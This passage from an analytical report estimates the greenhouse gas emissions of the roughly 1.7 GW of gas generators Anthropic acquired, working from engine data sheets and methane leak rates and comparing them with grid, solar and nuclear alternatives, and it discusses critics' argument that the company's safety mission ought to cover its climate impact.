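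Buying the generators commits Anthropic less firmly than the option it first considered, a long contract to buy power from OnePWR. That contract would probably have required payments whether or not Anthropic used the electricity, whereas an owner can switch its generators off. Anthropic could also keep them as backup once a site has a grid connection, or sell them. The new owner would presumably run them somewhere else, so a sale would reduce Anthropic's own emissions more than it would help the climate. A long contract for gas supply or pipeline space could commit the company more firmly than owning the generators does, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic has signed one for them.

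Joshi reads Anthropic's S-1 as a sign that it plans to use gas for the long term, because the company lists gas prices and competition for gas among its risks and describes renewable power as too expensive. The risk warnings are weak evidence, since a company that expected to use gas for only five years would have to give them too. The remark about cost is stronger evidence, because if Anthropic already thinks renewables are too expensive, it will be harder to persuade to switch once it owns generators.

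Lock-in is a bigger concern across the industry than for this one fleet. According to Joshi, fossil fuel plants made up 26% of the potential generation waiting for a grid connection in the United States in August 2024 and 51% two years later. Developers will cancel many of these plants, but those they build could run for 30 years or more.

### Whether safety includes the climate

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about ethics and safety, and Anthropic has built its reputation on being the more careful developer. It uses "safety" mainly to mean preventing harm from AI systems that people misuse or that act against human wishes. Yoder asked why the company's own effect on the climate "doesn't make the cut".

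The reasoning behind her question is roughly as follows. Anthropic asks for the public's trust because it says it takes responsibility for the harm its technology could do to people who never agreed to the risk. Greenhouse gases from its data centers also harm people who never agreed to it, many of them poor and some not yet born. Scientists understand this harm far better than the danger of an AI catastrophe. They can estimate how much warming a million tonnes of carbon dioxide causes, while estimates of the chance that AI escapes human control are mostly educated guesses. So a company that worries about the uncertain danger ought also to worry about the well-established one, particularly if it is contributing to it.

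Lodes also pointed to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and said there was no public benefit in exchanging people's clean air for computing power. The directors of such a company must weigh its purpose and the interests of the people it affects against returns to shareholders. But the law largely lets them decide how to do so, and a data center's neighbors can't sue to enforce that duty, so her point works better as a moral argument than as a legal one.

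One could reply that "AI safety" has a narrower meaning that excludes climate, but another part of the company would still be responsible for its emissions. The narrower meaning seems right, and adding climate would probably make the term less useful. Similarly, nobody expects the engineers who design a car's brakes to deal with smoke from the factory, but the carmaker still has to answer for it. A carmaker that advertised itself as the responsible one could expect harder questions about that smoke.

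A stronger reply is that a few million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year could be justified if advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity and having Anthropic among the leading developers makes that less likely. This depends on two claims that the critics need not accept. The first is that Anthropic's presence makes AI safer. Joshi, who called Anthropic "pretty clearly bad actors", blamed the worst effects of data center growth on panic and impatience, and a company that hurries to stay ahead may add to both. The second is that Anthropic needs gas to keep up. That is plausible for the first few years at a new site, but much less so for the decades the generators could last.

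Someone who accepts both claims could still ask Anthropic to publish its emissions, fit the best exhaust controls and sign contracts for new wind and solar power in the United States. These steps would cost some money but would hardly slow the company down.

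## How much greenhouse gas the generators would emit

If the generators ran at 80% of capacity all year, they would emit about 5.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or close to 0.4% of what American power plants emit. Methane would also escape from the engines and the gas supply. At plausible rates, it would raise the total to the equivalent of about 7.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide based on warming over 100 years, or about 11 million based on warming over 20 years. These estimates assume that the generators are piston engines and supply a data center's main power, since they would emit very little if used only as backup.

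### Carbon dioxide from the exhaust

The fleet's estimated carbon dioxide emissions equal the electricity it produces, multiplied by the fuel it burns per unit of electricity and the carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel.

The last number hardly varies. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. About 19 kg of methane provides that much heat, and each kilogram becomes 2.75 kg of carbon dioxide as its carbon combines with oxygen, for a total of about 52 kg. Pipeline gas also contains ethane and other gases that release more carbon dioxide for the same heat, which adds about a kilogram. The fuel listed in Caterpillar's *G3520H Performance Data Sheet* (2026), which is 92% methane, works out to 53.1 kg.

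A reasonable round number for an efficient gas engine is 8.5 million Btu per megawatt-hour. At a capacity factor of 80%, the fleet would produce 11.9 million MWh a year, so its emissions would be:

11.9 million MWh × 8.5 million Btu × 53 kg = 5.4 million tonnes

The same calculation gives 4.0 million tonnes at 60% and 6.7 million at 100%.

A data sheet from Caterpillar (2025) allows a more precise estimate for the G3520H, the 2.5 MW engine that is a plausible match for the order. Its nominal fuel use at full load is 7,895 Btu per kilowatt-hour. That number needs the correction for the heat in the exhaust's water vapor. Caterpillar's listed gas has 1,004 Btu per cubic foot with that heat and 905 without it, so the full heat rate is:

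7,895 × (1,004 ÷ 905) = about 8,760 Btu per kilowatt-hour

The engine therefore emits about 464 kg of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At 80% of capacity, the fleet would emit 5.5 million tonnes a year, only 3% more than the estimate based on the round number. Hot weather and altitude make little difference, since the engine uses about 1% more fuel at 4,300 feet and 85°F.

The data sheet also lists carbon dioxide emissions directly, at 395 grams per horsepower-hour, or about 552 kg per megawatt-hour. Caterpillar describes this figure as a maximum, and the nominal amount of fuel does not contain enough carbon to produce that much. Multiplying it by a year's output would overstate annual emissions by almost a fifth.

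Using advertised efficiency, by contrast, makes the emissions estimate too low. The product page for the Utah campus's engine, Caterpillar's *G3520K 3541 kW*, lists a maximum electrical efficiency of 46%, which would reduce the estimate for the fleet to 5.2 million tonnes. But the G3520H has an efficiency of 45% under standard test conditions, while its nominal fuel use implies 43%. If the G3520K has a similar gap, the estimate rises to about 5.4 million tonnes.

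A less efficient machine would make a much bigger difference. Based on a dealer's listing, *Cat 1300kW G3516*, Caterpillar's G3516 needs about 11 million Btu of fuel per megawatt-hour, a quarter more than the G3520H. The Monarch campus will use engines from the same family as the G3516, though perhaps a more efficient version. The table gives carbon dioxide in millions of tonnes a year for 1.7 GW of each machine at three capacity factors.

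| Machine | Million Btu per MWh | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round number for an efficient engine | 8.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| G3520H engine, 2.5 MW | 8.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Simple-cycle turbine, 35% efficient | 10.8 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| G3516 engine, 1.3 MW | 11.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |

### Running hours and spare machines

The 100% column is an upper limit that no real fleet would reach. With a fifth of the machines held as spares, the fleet can run at no more than 80% of capacity, and the data center will not always draw its maximum power. If its average draw is 85% of the maximum, the fleet runs at 68% of capacity and emits 4.7 million tonnes a year. Assuming a constant demand of 1.7 GW would overstate emissions by almost half.

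An operator without large batteries might keep the spare machines running too, with every engine below full power, so that the others can take over if one fails. A G3520H needs at least a minute to start and settle at its working speed. It burns 2% more fuel per unit of electricity at three-quarters load than at full load, and 6% more at half load. Running all the machines at 80% power, instead of four in five at full power, would add less than 0.1 million tonnes a year to emissions.

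If the generators supply main power, a capacity factor of 60 to 80% seems most likely, and efficient engines would then emit roughly 4 to 5.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If they run as backup for 100 hours a year, they would emit about 80,000 tonnes. Emissions therefore depend far more on whether Anthropic uses the generators for main power or backup than on which model it bought.

Anthropic could also get more out of the same fuel by using the engines' waste heat. The G3520H can deliver about 41% of its fuel's energy as usable heat, in addition to the electricity. According to AsphaltPro's *Cat Gensets Drive Four-Gigawatt Data Power Deal in Utah* (2025), the Utah campus will use its engines' waste heat to help with cooling, which reduces the electricity the site needs. Doing the same would lower the Anthropic data center's total emissions, though not its engines' emissions per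 megawatt-hour.

Carbon capture could reduce emissions much further. The project Caterpillar announced with OnePWR and Vero3 in March was meant to combine gas generators with equipment that captures carbon dioxide and stores it permanently underground. Capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide would cut emissions of the gas from 5.5 million tonnes to under 0.6 million, before counting the extra fuel the equipment needs. Capture would not remove much of the unburned methane. There is no public sign that Anthropic's purchase includes capture equipment, so the estimates here assume none.

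### Methane from the engines

Caterpillar lists 2.25 grams of unburned hydrocarbons per horsepower-hour for the G3520H at full load, including 0.31 grams of non-methane hydrocarbons. The remaining 1.94 grams is methane slip, or 2.7 kg per megawatt-hour, about 1.8% of the methane that enters the engine. At a capacity factor of 80%, the fleet would release about 32,000 tonnes of unburned methane a year.

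Caterpillar gives these numbers as maximums for steady running, so a new engine would probably release less. But the US Environmental Protection Agency's general emission factor for four-stroke lean-burn engines, such as the G3520H, is nearly twice Caterpillar's maximum, at 1.25 pounds of methane per million Btu of fuel, or about 5 kg per megawatt-hour. The agency's factor reflects older engines and is probably too high for new ones, but wear and poor tuning can increase methane slip over an engine's life.

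The choice of generator model affects methane emissions more than carbon dioxide emissions. The 1.3 MW Caterpillar G3516 emits up to 3.73 grams of methane per horsepower-hour at full load, nearly twice as much as the G3520H. At half load, the G3516's rate rises to 4.51 grams, while the G3520H's barely changes.

Operators usually install an oxidation catalyst, which removes carbon monoxide and many other unburned gases from the exhaust. But methane is harder to break down, and standard catalysts destroy little of it at the G3520H's exhaust temperature of about 740°F.

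To total methane and carbon dioxide emissions, scientists convert methane to CO2-equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a stated period. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, counted a tonne of fossil methane as 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 82.5 tonnes over 20 years.

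The 20-year and 100-year weightings differ because methane leaves the atmosphere much sooner than carbon dioxide. Methane traps far more heat while it is there, but it lasts only about 12 years on average, so roughly four-fifths of its effect comes in the first 20 years. Much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, and its accumulated effect over 100 years is three to four times its effect over 20. Methane therefore counts for less relative to carbon dioxide over the longer period.

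By these weightings, 32,000 tonnes of methane slip a year is equivalent to 1.0 million tonnes of CO2 when warming is measured over 100 years, or 2.7 million over 20 years. The 20-year figure is almost half the fleet's annual carbon dioxide emissions, even though less than 2% of the methane goes unburned.

### Leaks from wells and pipelines

Methane also escapes before the gas reaches the generators. Wells vent it, valves and seals leak it, unlit flares release it, and the compressor stations that push gas through pipelines lose some. These emissions occur on other companies' property, but the generators' demand is part of the reason the gas is produced.

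At full power all year, a fleet of G3520H engines would take in about 2.3 million tonnes of methane. If the supply chain leaked an amount equal to 1% of that, it would release 23,000 tonnes:

23,000 tonnes × 29.8 = 0.7 million tonnes CO2e over 100 years

23,000 tonnes × 82.5 = 1.9 million tonnes CO2e over 20 years

Field measurements suggest that a 1% methane loss rate is too low for much of the United States. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated losses of 2.3% of national gas production. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) used aircraft surveys of six oil and gas regions and found losses of about 3% overall, with regional rates from 0.75% to 9.6%.

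Not all of this leakage should be attributed to gas buyers, because many of the wells exist mainly to produce oil. An average of 2% seems reasonable for a fleet whose location and supplier are unknown, but the location could change that number a lot. The aircraft surveys found the highest losses on the New Mexico side of the Permian Basin, an oil region that extends into west Texas, where gas is often very cheap. A site chosen for its low gas price could therefore have an unusually leaky supply.

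The next table combines the three sources for G3520H engines at a capacity factor of 80%, in millions of tonnes of CO2e a year.

| Source | Over 100 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from the exhaust | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Methane slip, at Caterpillar's maximum | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Supply leaks of 2% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.6 | 11.2 |

The total still leaves out the carbon dioxide from processing the gas and pumping it through pipelines, which would add several percent.

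Methane also weakens the case for engines over turbines. On the same assumptions, but with almost no methane slip, a fleet of 35% efficient turbines would come to about 8.2 million tonnes measured over 100 years and 10.6 million over 20. The engines' total is lower over 100 years and slightly higher over 20. The gap is small enough that a well-tuned engine or a better turbine could reverse either result.

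Governments and companies normally report emissions with the 100-year weighting, so it is better for comparing the fleet's emissions with published totals. The 20-year weighting is better for estimating how much the fleet would speed up warming in the next couple of decades. If Anthropic shut the generators down after 20 years, most of the warming from their methane would fade within a few decades, but much of the warming from their carbon dioxide would remain.

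### Joshi's estimate and the comparison with cars

Joshi estimates emissions of about 6 million tonnes of CO2e a year. G3520H engines would have to run at 87% of capacity to emit that much as carbon dioxide alone, which is hard to do with a sensible number of spares. If methane slip (unburned methane in the exhaust) is included at the 100-year weighting, they would reach the same total at 74%, so his estimate is reasonable if the generators are the main power source. It is probably too low if it is also meant to cover leaks from the gas supply.

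Joshi also wrote that 6 million tonnes is equivalent to adding 1.8 million fossil-fueled cars to the road. He got this figure, which implies 3.3 tonnes per car, from an online calculator by Project Drawdown, a climate nonprofit. The Environmental Protection Agency's figure for a typical American passenger vehicle is 4.6 tonnes, assuming 11,500 miles a year at about 22 miles per gallon. At that rate, 6 million tonnes is what about 1.3 million cars emit. Joshi's figure may be fair for countries where people drive less or have smaller cars, but it is almost 40% too high for American cars.

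Running the generators for twenty years at a capacity factor of 80% would release about 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would warm the planet by only about 0.00005°C, based on the IPCC's central estimate of about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. The harm would still not be negligible, because it would be spread over billions of people and last for centuries. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, which would put the damage from the generators' emissions at about $1 billion a year. Such estimates depend heavily on the weight given to future generations, and the agency's range was $120 to $340 a tonne.

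### Anthropic's total emissions

The generators would account for only part of the company's emissions. Better Data Center Project estimated that the electricity for Anthropic's contracted American sites would cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of CO2e in 2028, with a middle case of 32 million. It identified the sites and the on-site gas plants that would serve them, worked out which grid plants would probably run more to supply the rest of the electricity, and applied an emission rate to each source.

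The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the company knows how much power the sites will use on average. At the group's emission rates, the low case implies an average draw of about 4 GW, the middle case 7.6 GW and the high case about 9 GW. The middle case may be somewhat high, since the group could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of Anthropic's contracts to particular sites, and data centers often open late. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the rest of the 15 GW under contract, some of which could be running by 2028.

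The generators' 5.5 million tonnes can't simply be added to the group's 32 million, because the generators have no known site. At a site not on the group's list, they would add to the total. At a listed site that the group expected to use grid power, they would mostly replace emissions it has already counted. The on-site gas plants on the list could also include some of the same machines, if OnePWR's orders were always meant for one of those sites.

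Joshi's estimate of nearly 20 million tonnes is for Anthropic's upcoming data center projects. At Better Data Center Project's emission rates, that would mean an average draw of about 4.8 GW, near the lower end of the group's range. He presents the generators as a separate point, so his 6 million tonnes for them should not be added to the 20 million unless they turn out to serve a project he left out.

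SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that Anthropic had also signed for 300 to 500 MW of gas generators from Enchanted Rock, whose machines are much smaller, at about half a megawatt each. If those ran as often as the OnePWR fleet and burned fuel as efficiently, they would add 1.0 to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

The Better Data Center Project analysis puts the latest annual emissions from Meta's electricity use at 5.9 million tonnes, before any credit for renewable energy contracts. The OnePWR generators alone could emit nearly as much. The analysis also cites an estimate of 105 million tonnes for all American data centers in 2024. The generators would add about 5% to that if they ran at 80% of capacity.

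### The whole industry's gas plants

The American electric power industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. A fleet of G3520H engines would add 0.3% to that if it ran at 60% of capacity, and 0.5% if it ran at 100%. A larger effect on national emissions would require many companies to make similar purchases.

*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, Bloomberg, 2026) estimated emissions from 99 proposed on-site gas plants with a combined capacity of 126 GW. It took the list of plants from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, and assumed that they would run at 60% of capacity, an industry average, and burn as much gas as a typical single-cycle generator. On these assumptions, the plants would emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Running them all the time would raise total power industry emissions by about a third.

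As a check on the estimate for Anthropic's generators, their method gives about 480 kg of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, within 4% of the G3520H figure. At a capacity factor of 60%, 1.7 GW of generators would emit 4.3 million tonnes a year by this method, compared with 4.1 million using the data sheet.

MIT Technology Review estimated higher total emissions than Bloomberg did, from less capacity. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026), it found that a little over 115 GW of planned on-site gas could emit 345 million tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035. That is 3.0 million tonnes per gigawatt, compared with Bloomberg's 2.5 million. Longer running hours could explain the difference, as could methane, which a CO2e total can include. At this rate, Anthropic's generators would emit about 5.1 million tonnes of CO2e a year.

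Both totals describe proposals, and developers will not build all of them. Day and Chediak warned that the rush for computing power had produced some "phantom projects". Cleanview counts only 4.9 GW of on-site gas operating at data centers and 15.8 GW under construction, figures that Newsroom America also reported. At Bloomberg's emission rate, those plants would emit about 52 million tonnes a year, or 3.5% of the power industry's total. That is a better estimate of annual emissions over the next few years than 318 million tonnes, although it will grow as more projects start construction.

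The largest estimates cover more than on-site gas. *TT#15*, a newsletter on the energy transition (Nelder, 2026), estimated that all planned American data centers could add up to 662 million tonnes a year, equal to 45% of the power industry's emissions. *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, an article from Harvard's school of public health (Feldscher, 2026), described hundreds of millions of tons from the hundreds of very large data centers that companies are building. By contrast, Grist cited Cornell University researchers who expected the data center expansion to add at most 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. The 44 million and 662 million estimates differ partly because of their dates and partly because of how many planned data centers each assumes will open.

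It is unclear whether these industry totals include Anthropic's generators. Bloomberg published its analysis in August, before the sale, but OnePWR had ordered the machines about two years earlier. BloombergNEF could have counted them if OnePWR or one of its customers had already proposed a plant that would use them. Whether they were counted makes little difference to the result, since 1.7 GW is 1.3% of the capacity on the list.

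One planned site in Pecos County, Texas, has an air permit that allows up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, The Texas Tribune reported, nearly five times what Anthropic's generators would emit at full power. Permits set a legal maximum, and developers usually ask for more than they expect to need, so the site would probably emit much less. A permit for Anthropic's generators would also give just an upper limit, and only operating records could show how much they ran.

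## What the gas power would replace

The generators' effect on the climate is the difference between emissions with the purchase and emissions without it. If Anthropic would otherwise have run the same data centers on today's grid, the purchase changes carbon dioxide emissions very little, because gas and coal plants would have produced most of the extra power. If Anthropic would otherwise have built a mostly solar supply, or no data center at all, the purchase adds nearly all of the 5.5 million tonnes a year. If another company would have bought the same machines and run them as much, the purchase adds almost nothing. What would have happened without the purchase is probably a mixture of these cases. The longer the generators remain the main source of power, the worse they compare with the alternatives.

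### The same data centers on the grid

A grid's average emission rate is the carbon dioxide its power plants release divided by the electricity they produce. Its marginal rate is the extra carbon dioxide they release when demand rises by one megawatt-hour. Suppose a region gets 10 GW from nuclear, wind and solar plants and 10 GW from gas plants that emit 400 kg per megawatt-hour. The average rate is 200 kg. When a 1 GW data center connects, the nuclear, wind and solar plants are already producing all they can, so the gas plants raise their output, and the marginal rate is 400 kg.

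The marginal rate is the better guide to how a new data center affects emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting, calls for marginal rates for judging decisions that change electricity use, according to *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026).

Better Data Center Project uses marginal rates for the same reason, so it assigns Anthropic's grid demand mainly to gas and coal plants, which can raise their output. The group estimates that Anthropic's American power emits 1,033 to 1,076 pounds of CO2e per megawatt-hour, at least a third more than the national average of 771 pounds in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary Data* (2025).

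The table compares the generators with plants they might displace. The coal plant is assumed to burn 10.5 million Btu per megawatt-hour and release 95 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu. The last column adds methane, weighted by its warming effect over 100 years, including unburned methane from the engines, gas supply leaks of 2% and a rough allowance for coal mines.

| Source of power | Million Btu per MWh | CO2, kg per MWh | CO2, lb per MWh | CO2e with methane, kg per MWh |
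|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combined-cycle plant | 6.3 | 335 | 740 | 400 |
| US grid average | n/a | 348 | 767 | n/a |
| Older combined-cycle plant | 7.5 | 398 | 880 | 480 |
| G3520H engine | 8.8 | 464 | 1,020 | 640 |
| Simple-cycle turbine, 35% efficient | 10.8 | 573 | 1,260 | 690 |
| Coal plant | 10.5 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,040 |

Per unit of electricity, the engine emits a third more carbon dioxide than the grid average and almost 40% more than a new combined-cycle plant, but less than half as much as a coal plant. Jenny Martos, who tracks gas plants for the research group Global Energy Monitor, told Grist that engines are less efficient than gas turbines and generally produce more emissions. That is true when engines are compared with combined-cycle plants, but a large modern engine is more efficient than a typical simple-cycle turbine.

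Whether the grid would be cleaner than the generators depends mainly on how much of the extra grid power would come from coal. If older combined-cycle plants supplied the rest, the grid would emit as much carbon dioxide as the generators when coal's share was 11%. Counting methane raises that break-even point to about 28%. Better Data Center Project expects coal to supply 11% of Anthropic's power and on-site gas about a quarter, so coal would supply about 15% of the grid power, which is between the two break-even points. At that share, the generators would emit about 0.3 million tonnes less carbon dioxide a year than the grid, but about 0.9 million tonnes more CO2e.

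Those differences are small enough that the choice of site could reverse them. On a grid with a lot of coal, the engines would be clearly cleaner. In west Texas, the grid sometimes has more wind and solar power than its lines can carry, and extra demand in those hours causes almost no emissions.

Marginal rates are less accurate for very large customers. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) tested them by simulating a constant 200 MW load at 1,000 random places and hours. Emissions rose 14% more than the rates predicted. A site using Anthropic's whole fleet would draw several times more power than the simulated load.

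A bigger limitation is that these rates cover only existing power plants. Over a decade or more, steady new demand leads companies to build plants, and the long-run marginal rate depends on which kinds they build. The International Energy Agency expects renewables to provide about 45% of the additional supply for data centers through 2035, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). If combined-cycle gas plants provided the rest, an extra megawatt-hour would add about 200 kg of carbon dioxide, and the generators would emit around 3 million tonnes a year more than the grid would for the same electricity. The gap in the United States is probably smaller, since Better Data Center Project counts some 200 GW of new fossil fuel plants in development for the grid, in addition to those dedicated to data centers.

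The average rate sometimes comes close to the long-run rate, but mostly by luck. *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (2025) compared the two for electric car charging in the western United States. The two rates nearly matched for the region as a whole, but the average was substantially too high in six of its eleven zones and too low in three.

### Solar, geothermal and nuclear power

Solar panels with batteries are the most plausible cleaner alternative, but running a data center on them day and night takes a very large system. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) estimates that a 627 MW data center in west Texas would need 2,705 MW of panels and a 903 MW battery able to run for ten hours. The panel capacity is more than four times the data center's demand because panels there average 28% of their maximum output and the battery loses a fifth of the energy that passes through it. Before tax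 credits, the electricity would cost $130 per megawatt-hour, compared with $61 from a combined-cycle gas plant, and the system would still run short after several cloudy days in a row.

In the same month, however, the investment bank Jefferies found solar with batteries cheaper than gas, according to RTO Insider's *Solar and Battery Cheaper than Gas, Jefferies Finds* (2026). The most likely explanation for the difference is that a standard solar and battery plant stores only a few hours of power, which is useful to a grid but not enough to run a data center alone.

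Solar might have been worth it for society even at S&P Global's higher cost. Power from Anthropic's generators costs about $65 per megawatt-hour with gas at $4 per million Btu, before maintenance. The solar design would cost about $65 more per megawatt-hour, or $140 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. That is below the Environmental Protection Agency's damage estimate of $190 a tonne, though backup for cloudy weeks would bring the cost closer to that estimate. Anthropic doesn't pay for the damage, so it has no financial reason to choose solar at that cost.

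Build time usually matters more to an AI company than the price of power. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled data centers with 100,000 AI chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW at sites across the continental United States. They compared a grid connection with off-grid solar and off-grid gas turbines, each required to meet full demand in 99% of hours. They assumed that solar would take two years to build, gas about four years including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection 2.5 to 5 years.

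On energy costs alone, the grid was usually cheapest, and gas was usually cheaper than solar at large sites. In west Texas, the best solar design cost $270 per megawatt-hour, twice S&P Global's figure, partly because it had to keep running through the worst cloudy spells. Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing lost during construction, at $2.40 per chip per hour, or $2.1 billion a year for 100,000 chips. The data center would use about 1 TWh a year, so even if solar cost $150 more per megawatt-hour than gas, the extra energy cost would take 14 years to equal the cost of a one-year delay. With the cost of delay included, solar was the cheapest option in 85% of locations.

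This result doesn't apply well to Anthropic. When the researchers assumed that gas would take three years, solar's share of locations fell to 56% and gas's rose to 35%. Anthropic's generators should be available within two years, which would remove most or all of solar's time advantage.

Off-grid solar is also unproven at this size. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a working example in Nevada with 12 MW of panels and batteries reused from electric vehicles. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. A larger system without a grid connection would need extra equipment to handle short circuits, because batteries and solar panels then deliver only slightly more than their normal current, which may be too little to trip ordinary circuit breakers. Engines deliver five to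 ten times their normal current.

Combining solar with gas avoids much of this difficulty, and Anthropic could still add solar to the generators it has bought. According to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), a 2024 study found that an off-grid system getting 44% of its power from renewables would cost nearly the same as an off-grid gas turbine. At that share, the fleet's emissions would fall from 5.5 to about 3.1 million tonnes a year.

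Even without batteries, solar panels could replace roughly a quarter of the gas burned at a sunny site. At S&P Global's price for panels, spread over 20 years at 8% interest, their electricity costs about $46 per megawatt-hour. The generators' fuel alone costs more than that when gas is above about $5 per million Btu. Solar would become cheaper at a somewhat lower gas price if running the engines less reduced their maintenance.

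Geothermal and nuclear plants can run day and night with very low emissions, but new ones would almost certainly have come too late. Floodlight's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* reported that the first small reactors were a decade away from commercial use. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier work predicting that the supply chain for advanced geothermal plants, which draw heat from deep rock, would mature too slowly for near-term AI demand. Small reactors would also be expensive. Using 2023 Texas prices, *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration* (2026) estimated that a data center would pay $153 per megawatt-hour of computing energy with a small reactor, $91 on the grid, and less than either with an on-site combined-cycle gas plant.

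Anthropic could help such plants get built by signing contracts now for power they will deliver later. *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (McClintock, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) scores data center power choices from −10 to 10 by how much they slow down or speed up the move away from fossil fuels. An ordinary grid connection scored 0. Adding a contract for new geothermal or nuclear power raised the score to 7.1, and adding one for wind or solar raised it to 4.7. Permanent off-grid gas scored −9.0, even with an efficient combined-cycle plant. The scores also reflect how much each investment costs, so they don't translate directly into tonnes of emissions.

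### Another buyer for the generators

Anthropic took over existing orders, and demand for generators is very strong. Owens (2026) reports in *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* that Caterpillar's order backlog reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the figure a year earlier. Caterpillar is already taking orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Morningstar's *Caterpillar Earnings*. If Anthropic had not stepped in when OnePWR ran short of money, another data center developer would probably have taken the generators and run them about as much, in which case the purchase mostly changed who burns the gas.

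This argument works if the number of generators is fixed, but manufacturers are expanding. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and Morningstar reported that the company had converted a closed marine engine plant to help meet demand. Manufacturers invest in this capacity because they expect orders to continue, and they have more reason to expect that when a wealthy customer pays $3.4 billion for orders that the first buyer couldn't afford.

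The share of a purchase that ends up as extra production is s ÷ (s + d), where s is the percentage by which manufacturers raise output when the price rises 1%, and d is the percentage by which other buyers cut their orders. If factories are full and can't expand, s is zero and the purchase adds no production. If s were 1 and d were 0.5, for example, two-thirds of the purchase would be extra production. The actual d is probably low because AI companies will pay a great deal to avoid delay, so the extra share should be large once factories have time to grow.

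The signal is probably stronger for engines than for turbines. Holbrook and colleagues found that utilities compete with data centers for turbines but are much less interested in engines, so engine makers' decisions about how much to expand depend more on AI companies. They also describe a resale market for turbines, in which one delivery slot sold for 16% above its fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. Some original buyers had no data center for the machines. No public evidence suggests that OnePWR was speculating this way, but a successful resale on this scale may encourage others to order equipment before they have a use for it.

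A reasonable guess is that most of the emissions in the first few years would have happened anyway, but the purchase will eventually lead to extra engines totaling perhaps half its capacity or more.

### A smaller or later data center

Anthropic told investors in a filing that access to power can limit its expansion, EconoTimes reported, so without the generators it might have opened a data center later or made it smaller. Each year of delay would avoid the full 5.5 million tonnes of emissions if the computing didn't happen anywhere else.

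Without the generators, the computing might well have happened elsewhere. If power is scarcer than chips, new generators allow more chips to run, and their emissions are additional. If chips are scarcer, the ones Anthropic could not power would go to a company that could power them, and the generators' effect on emissions would depend on the source of that company's electricity.

Anthropic would also have tried hard to find other power before accepting a delay, since Holbrook and colleagues estimate that about 20 days of a data center's revenue can equal the cost of its off-grid power plant. But generators can't prevent every delay. In August, Day and Chediak reported that the governor of Texas had announced a pause in data center approvals.

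Anthropic might instead have waited for a more efficient combined-cycle gas plant. Day and Chediak found that developers want these plants but are struggling to get the turbines. Holbrook and colleagues report that the main turbine makers have no slots available until after 2030. Compared with a new combined-cycle plant, the engines would emit about 1.5 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year, or 30 million tonnes over 20 years.

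Anderson (2026) examined the same trade-off in Alberta in *REVEALED*, written for the environmental news site DeSmog. The provincial government wants large data centers there to supply their own power from natural gas, and the turbine shortage could push developers toward piston engines. With help from a Carleton University laboratory, Anderson estimated that about 20 GW of gas plants would emit 76 million tonnes of CO2e a year in the lower case, and 128 million tonnes with dirtier machines that are easier to get.

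The second total is 68% higher, a wider gap than fuel efficiency alone would explain. Methane probably accounts for much of it. Under the table's assumptions, an engine's CO2e is about 60% higher than a new combined-cycle plant's over 100 years and about 80% higher over 20 years. The totals for Alberta are less useful as forecasts because, as Anderson acknowledges, developers are unlikely to build all 20 GW.

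### A few years or a few decades

Many developers plan to use on-site generators as a bridge, relying on them for main power until a grid connection arrives and then for backup. Holbrook and colleagues call this the most popular approach and say xAI's first Memphis data center followed it. But the industry may be moving away from it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Power First* that industry leaders at a September conference discussed on-site generation becoming permanent infrastructure.

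If Anthropic's generators ran at 80% of capacity for five years and then served as backup for 15, they would emit about 29 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 110 million if they ran as main power for all 20. Switching to backup would avoid less than that difference, because generating the grid electricity that replaced them would also cause emissions. If that electricity came from new combined-cycle plants, switching after five years would avoid about 23 million tonnes. If the mix included 45% renewables, switching would avoid about 47 million.

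McClintock and colleagues gave seven years of on-site gas followed by a grid connection a score of −3.3, much better than the −9.0 for permanent gas. They adjusted the score for the share of the generators' 20-year life spent supplying the site. This adjustment is fair if the generators then sit idle as backup, but too generous if the owner sells them to another data center that runs them for the remaining 13 years.

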